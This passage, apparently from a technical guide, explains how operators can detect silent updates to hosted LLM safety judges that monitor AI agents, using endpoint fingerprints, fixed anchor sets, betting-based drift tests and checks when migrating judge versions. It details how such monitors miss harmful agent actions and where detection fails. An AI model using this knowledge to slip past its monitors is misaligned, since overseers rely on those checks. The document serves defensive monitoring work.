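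They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Closed models had fewer suspected changes, but this doesn't show that they are stable, partly because most of the endpoints served open models. The rate per endpoint was also lower for closed models, at about 0.27 suspected changes per year compared with 1.08 for the rest, assuming that all the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure served closed models. This difference may be real, since many companies host open models and each chooses its own hardware and software.

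But the study could include only endpoints that returned log probabilities, and none of the ten providers was Anthropic or Google. It therefore could not detect Anthropic's three server bugs of August and September 2025, which fell within the study period. OpenAI's endpoints add up to only 6.9 years of observation, so by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 3 / 6.9 = 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every two years and four months. The strict cut-offs would also have missed many small updates. In the two-token example above, *S* was only 0.6 even though the first token's probability fell from 90% to 74%.

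No one confirmed the 37 changes either. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 were probably duplicates, because they appeared on both the free and paid endpoints of the same model.

### What a fingerprint can miss

A harmless probe may never reach the part of the service that has changed. Anthropic blocks some requests to its most capable public models and may pass them to another model, currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. It updated the classifier behind these blocks on August 6, 2026, on its own platform first and on other companies' clouds later. After such an update, a different model might be judging an agent's plan to culture a pathogen, even though the response to a probe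 consisting of the letter "x" would look the same as before.

Changes to hidden instructions can also go unnoticed. Miao and colleagues added system prompts or altered the settings without changing the model. Their test sometimes raised an alarm over a harmless, neutral instruction, but for Claude Sonnet 5.5 it missed some changes they classed as large in all 100 checks.

A change is also harder to detect when it affects only some requests. Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a check of 15 requests would have included only two or three affected ones, which could easily look like noise. Larger samples help. In Miao and colleagues' simulations, where a substitute model handled half the requests, the typical error in estimating its share fell from about six percentage points with 50 answers per prompt to three with 200. The simulations assumed that the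 provider routes probes like any other traffic, which would be false if it sent only long or difficult requests to another model.

A positive result can come from a change that doesn't make the judge worse. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues got an alarm on a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Some endpoints keep changing. In November 2025, nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model on the host DeepInfra gave an alarm, while the same model on its developer's own API stayed stable throughout. Only tests on labelled items can show whether a change affects how much harm the judge misses.

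### A workable schedule

No single probe covers all of this, but an operator can afford several.

| How often | What to send | What to look for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With every verdict | Nothing extra | A new model name, refusals, unreadable verdicts | None |
| Hourly, if the API allows it | "x" with log probabilities, or five border inputs | A lasting shift | $0.14 to $2.20 a year |
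| Daily | 250 short multiple-choice requests | A low combined p-value | $1 to $18 a year |
| Daily | A few harmful items per category, with the judge's real prompt | Refusals, missing scores, a different model name | The price of the verdicts |

The harmful items can set off the provider's filters, which makes up for the main weakness of the other probes. All the probes should use the same host, endpoint, account and settings as the judge. Spreading them over the day also helps, since a provider may treat requests differently when its servers are busy.

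The operator can also record, at no extra cost, the number of prompt tokens that the API reports for a fixed probe. If the number changes, the provider has probably altered the tokenizer or the hidden text around the prompt. An unchanged number is weak evidence that the model is the same. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) used such counts to try to identify related models and recognised only half of the eligible pairs in its final test.

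It makes sense to run the probes for a week or two before relying on them, to learn how much the endpoint normally varies. A daily test at the 1% level will give three or four false alarms a year. If the operator acts only when a second run with new samples is also positive, the rate falls to about one false alarm in 27 years, assuming the runs are independent. A temporary fault could affect both runs, so the second should come a few hours after the first.

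In the earlier example, the update let through ten more harmful actions each day it went undetected. An operator with that much at stake could run the 250 requests every hour for between $26 and $420 a year.

### When a probe finds a change

After a second positive run, the operator should rule out causes on its own side, such as an edited prompt, a new version of the client software or a gateway that handles a setting differently. If it finds none, the provider's changelog or status page may explain the change. The cause can be a change to the API itself, as when OpenAI, with GPT-6.2, changed how one of its APIs handles the field for top-level instructions, where an operator might have put the rubric. If nothing public explains the change, the operator can send the provider the dates and raw outputs, though it may get no more of an answer than Chauvin and colleagues did.

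The operator should treat the judge's measured error rates as out of date until someone rescores the labelled items. Meanwhile, the operator can lower the alarm threshold, send more of the passed actions to reviewers, or switch to a backup judge it has already tested. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets set safety standards. Such a gate works for a pinned judge, but when the operator uses an alias, the new model is already giving verdicts by the time a probe detects it. The gate can then only take the judge out of use, which requires a backup.

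An operator who keeps using the changed judge needs a new baseline, and probably new border inputs, because the old ones may no longer be borderline. The old fingerprint is still worth keeping because, if the provider reverses the change, later answers will match it again and the operator will know which verdicts came from the changed model.

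## Telling a changed judge from a changed system

In the earlier example, an update to the judge cut the daily alarms from about 1,045 to 535 while the agents behaved as before. An operator who sees only the alarm count could instead conclude that an update made the agents safer or that customers started asking for different work. Changes in the monitored model or its traffic are called system drift, while a change in how the judge scores the same items is called judge drift.

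If the operator mistakes a more lenient judge for a safer agent, ten more harmful actions a day will keep getting through. If it mistakes a more dangerous agent for a stricter judge, it may raise the threshold and let even more harm through.

Monitoring the judge's scores more closely doesn't establish whether the judge or the system it monitors has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares the distribution of a classifier's recent scores with a stored reference. On mixed production traffic, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic, because the traffic alone had shifted the scores. A fingerprint of the endpoint can show that the model behind it has changed, but not whether that change explains the missing alarms.

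### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a group of items, whose text and human labels never change, that the judge scores repeatedly. Because the items are fixed, a worse agent or a new kind of customer can't affect the scores. If the scores move by more than ordinary variation, the cause must be the judge or something around it, such as its prompt or a content filter.

The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) uses the same idea to check the people who score national school tests. Current scorers rescore a pool of answers from an earlier test, and NCES compares the new scores with the old ones. For questions with two or three possible scores, NCES expects the agreement to stay within 8 percent of the earlier agreement between scorers, and it investigates questions where agreement is too low.

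A fixed tolerance works well enough when somebody checks once every few years. The operator of a judge would like to check after every anchor, but with an ordinary significance test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

### A test that can be checked at any time

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) solves this problem with an anytime-valid test, whose limit on false alarms holds no matter how often the operator checks the result.

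Before monitoring starts, people score every anchor on each rubric, from 0 to 1. At regular intervals, the software then picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it. It calculates

rescaled gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2.

A rescaled gap of 0.5 means the judge and the human agree, and a lower value means the judge was harsher than the human. The baseline is the original judge's average rescaled gap over the whole anchor set, so a judge that has always been slightly generous doesn't trigger an alarm just for staying that way.

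The software keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each anchor, it multiplies the total by

factor = 1 + bet × (baseline − rescaled gap).

This total grows if the judge has become harsher. A second total, with a minus sign in front of the bet, grows if the judge has become more lenient. The software has to choose the size of the bet before it sees the judge's new score, and keep the bet small enough that the total can't fall below zero.

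Suppose the original judge scored the anchors 0.04 above the human labels on average, so the baseline is 0.52. A stricter judge then replaces it. With the bet fixed at 1, the first four anchors might go as follows.

| Human score | Judge's score | Rescaled gap | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.145 | 1.145 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.020 | 1.168 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.895 | 1.045 |
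| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.270 | 1.327 |

The total for the bet on a more lenient judge would have fallen to 0.68 by then. Four anchors are too few to prove anything, but the evidence multiplies with each new anchor. If the judge's scores drop by 0.15, the average factor is 1.075. If every anchor gave exactly 1.075, the total would pass 100 after 64 anchors.

Li's software calculates each bet from the earlier anchors. If *d* is the baseline minus the rescaled gap, the bet is roughly the average of *d* over those anchors divided by the average of *d*². The bet is therefore larger when the earlier shortfalls have been consistent. After the first three anchors in the table, it would be about 1.85.

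#### Why frequent checks are safe

If the judge hasn't changed, the rescaled gap equals the baseline on average, so the average factor is 1 whatever the bet. The total then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt. Even if the gambler plans to stop on reaching $100, they will end with no more than $1 on average, so their chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100. This is Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. It limits the chance that the total will ever reach 100, so the limit holds even if the total is checked every minute.

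With *R* rubrics there are 2*R* totals, one for each direction on each rubric. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below α, Li sets the threshold at

2*R* / α.

For five rubrics and α = 0.1, the threshold is 10 / 0.1 = 100. Each of the ten totals has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching it by luck, so the chance that any of them does is at most 10%.

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't cover how quickly the test detects a real change. The totals tend to shrink while nothing is changing, and a bet based on a long history without change grows slowly once the judge does change. In Li's experiments the judge always changed early, after about 60 anchor scores. An operator who runs the test for years could restart the totals every month, but each restart adds a new 10% risk of a false alarm, which comes to about one a year. Setting α to 0.01 would cut that to about one in eight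 years, with a threshold of 1,000 instead of 100.

### Deciding between the judge and the system

The anchors show only whether the judge has changed, so the operator also needs a test for system drift. In Li's version, a cheap model scores every new item, and the judge, a stronger model, scores about 30% of them. Another set of running totals grows when scores for a particular topic and rubric fall more than 0.05 below their usual level. This test relies on the judge being correct, so a stricter judge can set it off even if the system has not got worse.

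Li combines the two tests in a rule with three possible verdicts:

- **None**, if neither test raises an alarm.
- **Judge**, if the anchors raise an alarm before the system test does, or within a set number of items afterwards.
- **System**, if the system test raises an alarm and the anchors don't raise one within that number of items.

The set number of items, called the guard window, gives the anchors time to raise an alarm when a changed judge triggers the system test first. In one of Li's runs, the judge became stricter at item 300. The anchors raised an alarm at item 735 and the system test at item 1,098, so the verdict was "judge". If the system test had come first and the window had been too short, the operator would have wrongly blamed the product.

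A longer window delays every "system" verdict. The risk of wrongly concluding that an unchanged judge has changed still stays at or below α, because the limit on the anchors' false alarms applies over any length of time.

If the judge and the system have both changed, the rule gives "judge". Li chose this because an alarm based on a changed judge's scores can't be trusted. The operator has to measure the new judge's errors before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

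### What Li's experiments found

Li tested the method on two collections of about 1,500 items each. One contained assistant answers with human ratings on five rubrics, and the other contained summaries with ratings on four. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items, any change occurred at item 300, and there were 60 runs per condition. The main setup had 200 anchors and scored one after every five items.

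The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li changed it in three ways: replacing it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient; giving it a stricter prompt; and subtracting 0.25 from its scores. For two of these changes, the table shows how many of the 60 runs ended in the correct verdict, "judge".

| Change to the judge | Anchors | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 200, one every 5 items | 60 | 50 |
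| Replaced by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 150, one every 8 items | 37 | 23 |
| Replaced by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50, one every 20 items | 4 | 4 |
| Scores lowered by 0.25 | 200, one every 5 items | 60 | 55 |
| Scores lowered by 0.25 | 50, one every 20 items | 12 | 2 |

The model swap moved average scores by no more than 0.072 on any rubric, so detecting it in all 60 runs on the assistant answers is impressive. The paper reports 58 detections in another comparison, probably because two of the alarms came before the swap. Detection was slow, with a median delay of 498 items (about 100 anchor scores) on the assistant answers and 555 items on the summaries.

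With too few anchors, the method missed the lenient swap in 56 of 60 runs and gave the verdict "none". Too few anchors led to a worse mistake when the judge became much harsher. The system test registered the lower scores long before the anchors did, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and 58 of 60 on the summaries. An operator following those verdicts would have rolled back a product that had nothing wrong with it.

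The lenient swap was never attributed to the system, but the anchors are only part of the reason. Li's system test reacts only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. The stricter prompt, which told the judge to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to choose the lower score when undecided, was a fairer test because it could trigger both alarms. Li ran it 120 times on each collection, and in half of those runs the product also got worse.

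| Guard window | Assistant answers: system blamed, out of 120 | Summaries: system blamed, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The summaries did better because the stricter prompt lowered their scores more, by up to 0.23 compared with 0.15, so the change showed up in the anchors sooner. A change that barely affects the scores is harder to attribute.

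When only the system got worse, the rule correctly identified it as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries. It wrongly identified the judge as the cause in two runs on each. In the other 17 runs on the assistant answers, it gave the verdict "none", so there it missed a real decline more often than it attributed one to the judge.

#### Comparison with ordinary tests

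Li also ran a rolling z-test on the same anchor scores, comparing recent scores with the baseline and declaring a change at the usual 5% significance level. When repeated after every new anchor, the z-test produced false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams of assistant answers and 67% of those of summaries, while the betting test produced false alarms on 3% of each.

Li calibrated Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, on 60 unchanged streams, which kept its false alarms at 8% or lower. It then detected the model swap in only 8% of runs on the assistant answers and 40% on the summaries. An operator with a hosted judge would also struggle to calibrate the detector, because calibration requires many anchor scores from a period when the judge definitely didn't change.

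### How far the results carry over

These are the most direct published experiments on distinguishing judge drift from system drift, but they come from one author and concern the quality of answers and summaries, not whether a monitor catches dangerous actions.

The model swap is also an imperfect substitute for a silent update. Retraining a model under the same name would probably change it less than replacing a Pro model with a cheaper Flash one, and smaller changes take more anchors to detect.

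Li ran the experiments on saved scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score and the baseline was exact. A hosted judge's scores vary from one call to the next, so any baseline is an estimate. Leong had the same problem with a similar betting test, whose reference value came from 500 scores although the guarantee requires the true average. Even a small error in the baseline can compound over thousands of anchors until an unchanged judge triggers an alarm. An operator can reduce the error by scoring every anchor several times at the start, and can also require the gap to move by some minimum amount before it counts as evidence, as Li does with the 0.05 allowance in the system test.

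The test tracks average scores, so it can miss a change that raises some scores and lowers others. When scoring the correctness of assistant answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged within 0.01 of the original judge but gave the same score as it on only 70% of items. Li also pools anchors across topics, so a change limited to one topic, such as code, would be harder to catch.

The labels can also become outdated. An outdated label doesn't raise an alarm by itself, because it affects the baseline and the new gaps equally. But if the operator rewrites its policy and updates the judge's rubric to match, the judge may move away from the old labels because it is applying the new policy correctly. After such a change, people need to relabel the anchors and the operator needs to calculate a new baseline.

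### Anchors for a safety judge

The operator should choose known harmful items from each important category, harmless items that look dangerous, and borderline cases for the safety judge's anchor set. A random sample of traffic isn't enough, just as it isn't for the test set. A practitioner's blog post, *The Eval Harness Whose Judge Model Was Upgraded Silently* (tianpan.co, 2026), recommends covering the whole range of scores and including items that a one-point shift would move across the threshold, because changes show up there first.

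Harmful and harmless anchors need separate averages. If a new judge scores the harmful anchors lower and the harmless ones higher, it has become worse at both, but the average over all anchors may not change.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the calculation is simple. Suppose the judge caught 90% of the harmful anchors at the start. A total that bets on a lower catch rate can multiply by 7/9 for every harmful anchor the judge catches and by 3 for every one it misses. If the judge hasn't changed, the average factor is

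0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.

Two groups of anchors and two directions give four totals, so the threshold at α = 0.1 is 40. If the catch rate falls to 70%, as in the running example, the total typically passes 40 after about 24 harmful anchors. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 300, even with bets of the ideal size, which nobody knows in advance.

Random harmless anchors are much less informative. Detecting a drop in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% would take about 2,400 of them. Borderline items are more useful because when a judge flags about half of them, that share can easily rise or fall.

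These counts include repeated scores of the same anchor, so a small set can produce an alarm quickly. But scoring the same 50 anchors every day can't show how the judge treats other inputs. At one cent per verdict, an operator with 200 harmful anchors can score all of them every day for $2.

Agreement on such a set isn't an estimate of how often the judge agrees with people on real traffic. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), a study of re-marking school tests, shows that agreement figures can mislead when the re-marked sample doesn't represent all the answers. The same applies to automated scoring. Reweighting the sample corrects the expected value of the figures, but the usual significance tests may still not be valid. To tell whether the judge or the system changed, comparing each group of anchors with its own baseline is enough.

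#### Keeping anchors private and realistic

If the anchors get into a provider's training data, a new version may have learned the answers and so perform better on the anchors than on real traffic. The operator should keep the anchors out of public repositories, use an account whose data the provider doesn't train on, and avoid using the anchors to tune the rubric.

Anchors should also look like ordinary requests. School-testing programmes commonly take a similar approach, mixing answers that experts have already marked into the pool that scorers are working through, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*. For a hosted judge, this means sending anchors with the same prompt, endpoint and settings that the monitor uses, so that the provider's routing and filters treat them like any other action.

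Those filters may block the judge from scoring some anchors. This happened with three of Li's assistant answers under the stricter prompt, and Li substituted the original judge's scores. Substituting scores hardly matters for three items out of 1,498, but in a set full of harmful items it could hide the change the operator is looking for. The operator should count refusals separately and set a separate alarm for them.

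Sending the same dangerous material every day can also get an account suspended. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided proprietary models partly because submitting harmful requests for judgement had frequently led to account suspensions. An operator should get the provider's written permission first, since a suspension would shut down the monitor as well as the test.

#### The system test and the size of the effect

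Li's system test also needs changes because it checks only for falling quality. For a safety monitor, it needs to detect both rises and falls in the number of alarms, since a lenient judge raises fewer.

Total alarms are also a weak measure of the agent's behaviour when harm is rare. If harmful actions doubled from 50 to 100 a day, the original judge in the running example would raise about 1,090 alarms instead of 1,045, an increase close to ordinary daily variation. The alarms that reviewers confirm as real would double from 45 to 90. A system test based on confirmed alarms would detect a more dangerous agent much sooner than one based on total alarms.

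Once the anchors point to the judge, the operator can work out how much of the change it explains by having the new judge score a sample of old actions from the log:

change in alarm rate = (new judge on new actions − new judge on old actions) + (new judge on old actions − old judge on old actions).

The first bracket is the part of the change due to the system, and the second is the part due to the judge. Suppose the old judge flagged 104 of 10,000 saved actions and the new judge flags 53 of the same ones. If the new judge also flags 53 of every 10,000 new actions, the first bracket is zero and the judge accounts for the whole drop. Scoring the saved actions with the new judge costs $100 at one cent per verdict.

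### When the cases change and the judge doesn't

An unchanged judge can still get worse at its job if it starts receiving different cases. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, also call this judge drift, which they define as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the human policy it is meant to apply. Such a judge would still give the old items the same scores as before.

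They tested it on German and English conversations with shopping chatbots. People had rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. This data is closer to safety monitoring than Li's, but still far from cases such as an agent deleting a database. Each stream had 500 conversation turns. An automated procedure rewrote the judge's prompt at set points, using the human ratings collected so far.

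The mix of ratings changed abruptly after item 214. The model and the prompt stayed fixed between items 163 and 265, so a change in the judge could not explain a change in its errors over that stretch. In one condition, where GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and used a rubric rewritten by a stronger model, the typical error rose from 0.37 points before the shift to 0.66 after it. With the same setup on another kind of stream, it rose from 0.36 to 1.10.

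Tuning on the earlier traffic may have caused much of this. The original, untuned prompt didn't get worse on either of those kinds of stream. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the tuned prompts had become too specialised, but don't claim to have proved it. The published figures imply that the untuned prompt's error also rose on a third kind of stream, from under 0.5 to nearly 0.8, so leaving a prompt untuned doesn't always prevent it from getting worse.

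Rewriting the prompt again eventually helped. In the first condition, the error was still 0.69 after the update at item 265 and fell to 0.52 after the one at item 417. The researchers ran only three streams of each kind. The procedure also received an accurate human rating after every turn, whereas a real operator would get far fewer ratings, and later.

#### Evidence from safety classifiers

Unchanged safety classifiers have the same weakness. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, added prompts and replies from ten new categories of harm to the traffic of Llama Guard 3. The classifier missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of unsafe items, depending on the category, while its rate of wrongly blocked items never exceeded 7%. These rates are approximate because another model supplied the reference labels.

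An update to the monitored model can have a similar effect if it changes the model's writing style. Eiras and colleagues found that some judges missed more harm in restyled replies. Accuracy also depends on the kinds of request users send. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' average accuracy was below 60% over all the harmful requests, but 70% on the 41 requests they handled best. If users sent fewer requests like those 41 and more like the others, accuracy would fall without any change to the judge.

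Frozen anchors can't reveal any of this, since neither they nor the judge has changed. The operator also needs newly labelled items from current traffic, including some that the judge passed.

| Scores on frozen anchors | Error rates on newly labelled traffic | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | If alarms have moved, the monitored model or its traffic has changed |
| Steady | Worse | The judge is the same, but it handles the new cases badly |
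| Changed | Changed | The judge has changed, and the system may have changed too |
| Changed | Steady | The judge has changed in ways that current traffic hardly shows |

Sandoval and Topcu tried to reduce the labelling by training small probes on the classifier's internal activations to estimate whether each verdict was wrong. A monitor based on these estimates raised an alarm in all 100 simulated runs, typically when about 11.5% of the traffic came from the new category. It also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 unchanged streams. An operator can use this method only with a self-hosted judge, because hosted APIs don't expose the activations.

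Comparing the distribution of the classifier's scores worked almost as well. It detected all 100 changes, typically when 13.4% of the traffic was new, and raised no false alarms on the 90 unchanged streams. Some hosted judges, including OpenAI's moderation model, return scores. But Leong's results suggest that real traffic would cause more false alarms, and harm that makes up far less than a tenth of the traffic might never trigger this test.

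After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled up to 1,200 new items in batches of 300, retrained the probes, and used another 300 labels to check the result. This brought performance back to within five percentage points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels per case. They retrained the classifier itself only as a last resort. An operator with a hosted judge could use the new labels to revise the rubric or the threshold instead.

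Updating the reference for normal traffic after every alarm can cause the monitor to miss later changes in traffic. Sandoval and Topcu introduced several new categories one after another and added each to the reference traffic once they had repaired the probes. In two of the five sequences, a later category raised no alarm because the reference already contained so much harmful material that the new items no longer stood out.

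## Moving to a new judge version

Sooner or later an operator has to change judges, because the provider retires the snapshot or because a newer model looks better. In a planned move, unlike a silent update, both versions are available for a while, so the operator can find out how the new scores differ from the old ones.

### Three ways the scores can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, treat a judge as a measuring instrument. In simplified form, its score is

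score = *g*(weighted sum of criteria + offset).

For a safety judge, the criteria might be how much damage an action does and whether the user asked for it. The weights set how much each criterion counts, and *g* turns the total into a number on the judge's scale. A new version can change the offset, the weights or *g*.

The scores below are invented. The old judge raises an alarm at 0.60 or above.

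| Action | Old judge | All scores shift | Order changes | Scores bunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a customer table (harmful) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Emails a password (harmful) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Deletes a temporary file (harmless) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Reads a settings file (harmless) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A change in the offset shifts all the scores by the same amount. The emailed password now gets through, but the operator can restore every old verdict by lowering the threshold to 0.45.

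A change in the weights can change how the judge ranks items. The temporary file now scores higher than the customer table, so any threshold that catches both harmful actions also flags a harmless one. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because two items with the same old score may now have different scores. The operator has to use the new judge to rescore any stored items whose scores still matter, and measure its error rates from scratch. If the new judge is worse at ranking harmful items, the operator should keep the old one.

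If *g* becomes nearly flat, the scores bunch together and no longer distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Every threshold then flags almost everything or almost nothing, so the operator should not switch to the new judge.

### Three upgrades of open models

Zhang and Yang looked for these changes in three upgrades of open models. They identified each version by a hash, so the weights couldn't change during the study. The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, which human reviewers had already rated for soundness. Of these proposals, 48 served as anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

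The researchers preregistered the study. They recorded each stage's prompts, settings and analysis code before the judges produced any output for that stage, so they couldn't pick a convenient analysis afterwards. They also logged 17 later amendments.

The table expresses the shifts as multiples of the scores' standard deviation. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group.

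| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Separation, old to new | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Two of the three judges became more lenient in their newer versions, though many people expect newer judges to be stricter. Qwen's scores mostly shifted as a whole, while Gemma's ranking of the proposals changed. Gemma became stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers liked least, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they liked most. This was an improvement, because the new Gemma's scores matched the reviewers' soundness ratings better than those of any of the other five judges,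 with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35. But Gemma's users still couldn't convert their old scores. For both Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the item-by-item variation in the gap between versions.

The new Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed slightly more for flawed anchors than for sound ones. The problem was in converting its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning cut the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to 65%. When the same two versions reviewed code, the scores didn't bunch at all. An operator therefore has to test a new judge with the monitor's own prompt and the kind of items it will see.

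The 59% figure needs some caution because the tie-breaking rule decides most of the selection when nearly all scores are tied. Also, when the old Mistral scored the pool again, 38% of its top 30% changed. In a separate comparison that allows for this kind of noise, Zhang and Yang attribute 14 percentage points of turnover to the Mistral upgrade, 12 to Qwen's and 35 to Gemma's.

The study also tested whether the versions disagreed because they knew different things. Giving Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gap, and the results rule out an effect of 0.14 standard deviations or more. Adding background to a judge's prompt is therefore unlikely to reverse the change in its judgments after an upgrade.

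### A test of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a short test before switching to a new judge version. The old and new versions both score a few dozen anchors several times. This takes about 200 calls in all, which would cost $2 at one cent per verdict. The operator then makes three checks in order.

| What to check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching | More than half the scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
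| Order | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Shift | More than 10% of items cross the pass mark | Recalibrate |

The researchers set these limits after they had some of the data, so the test's sensible results for the three open models are weak evidence. They then froze the limits and tried them on two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, so the test result was to recalibrate. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% crossed the pass mark. Recalibrating with the anchors cut the share that crossed to 19%. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one, and the test result was again to recalibrate.

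However, those trials used only the limits for bunching and for the pass mark. The rank agreement between the two GPT versions on the anchors was 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 that each version had with itself. Under the table's rule, the operator should have rescored for both GPT and Qwen. The order check as written may be too sensitive to distinguish a simple shift from a real reordering, so an operator could treat a small shortfall as a reason to look at individual items.

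About 24 anchors were enough to reproduce the result for judges that worked properly, provided the sample included both sound and flawed anchors. A sample that size can reveal a broken scale but is far too small to measure a miss rate, and none of the anchors concerned harm.

### Whether the new version is a better judge

An upgrade that keeps the same scale may still bring no improvement. Yang and colleagues found no significant gain between successive MiniMax releases. Across their 18 comparisons of neighbouring models, only two gains remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

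Many verdicts can also change while the average stays the same. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had 23 models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families judge how well passages answered search queries, and counted the verdicts that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. With a simple prompt, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made 2.3% of verdicts newly wrong, and moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini made 28.0% newly wrong. Llama 3.1 was much more accurate than Llama 3, yet 6.7% of its verdicts were newly wrong. The paper describes these percentages as shares of the old version's correct verdicts, but they match its accuracy figures only if they are shares of all verdicts.

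The prompt also affected the result. On one set of passages, GPT-5 mini was 20 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o mini with the simple prompt, but 6 points more accurate with a detailed rubric. However, the rubric also led to some verdicts in which the reasoning was sound but the score contradicted it. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the newly wrong verdicts within the Gemini Flash family, and it put 18% of the rubric cases in this category.

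Changing only the judge's prompt can have as large an effect as changing the model. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, ChatGPT scored the same eight Gemini outputs with three versions of a judge prompt, and the average score went from 0 to 8 to 10 out of 10. The sample is too small for the size of the jump to mean much, but an operator who edits the rubric should test the result as if it were a new judge.

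All of these experiments concern quality or relevance, while the evidence on harm detection comes from narrower systems. When Lee and colleagues rescored their test items with a new version of Jev, the two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. The update did little harm, but it also left Jev's misses almost unchanged.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found much larger changes. They studied probes that flag harmful prompts from a model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%, then replaced the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At 100,000 actions a day, that would be about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. The AUROC, which measures only how well a probe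 ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, fell by less than 0.006.

Updating Mistral 7B Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. The share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. False alarms also fell by about 95%, so an operator watching the alarm count would have seen far fewer alarms.

When the model changed, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of 18 tests. Eight of those 11 were among nine tests that mostly replaced a raw base model with its chat version, a bigger change than most operators will make. The other nine tests covered new releases and later training steps, and the rate changed that much in three of them. Any monitor that compares a score with a fixed threshold runs the same risk, although these tests used probes on small, old models rather than a hosted judge.

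### The migration, step by step

#### Set the acceptance limits first

An operator should write down what would count as failure before seeing a new judge's scores, because after weeks of work it will be tempted to excuse a poor result. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, does this for a guardrail that it retrains to catch new threats. A new version goes live only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and its score on every earlier threat has dropped by no more than 5 points. The rule seems to have worked over six rounds. The F1 score on the first threat was 96.7 when the company added that threat and 96.2 five versions later.

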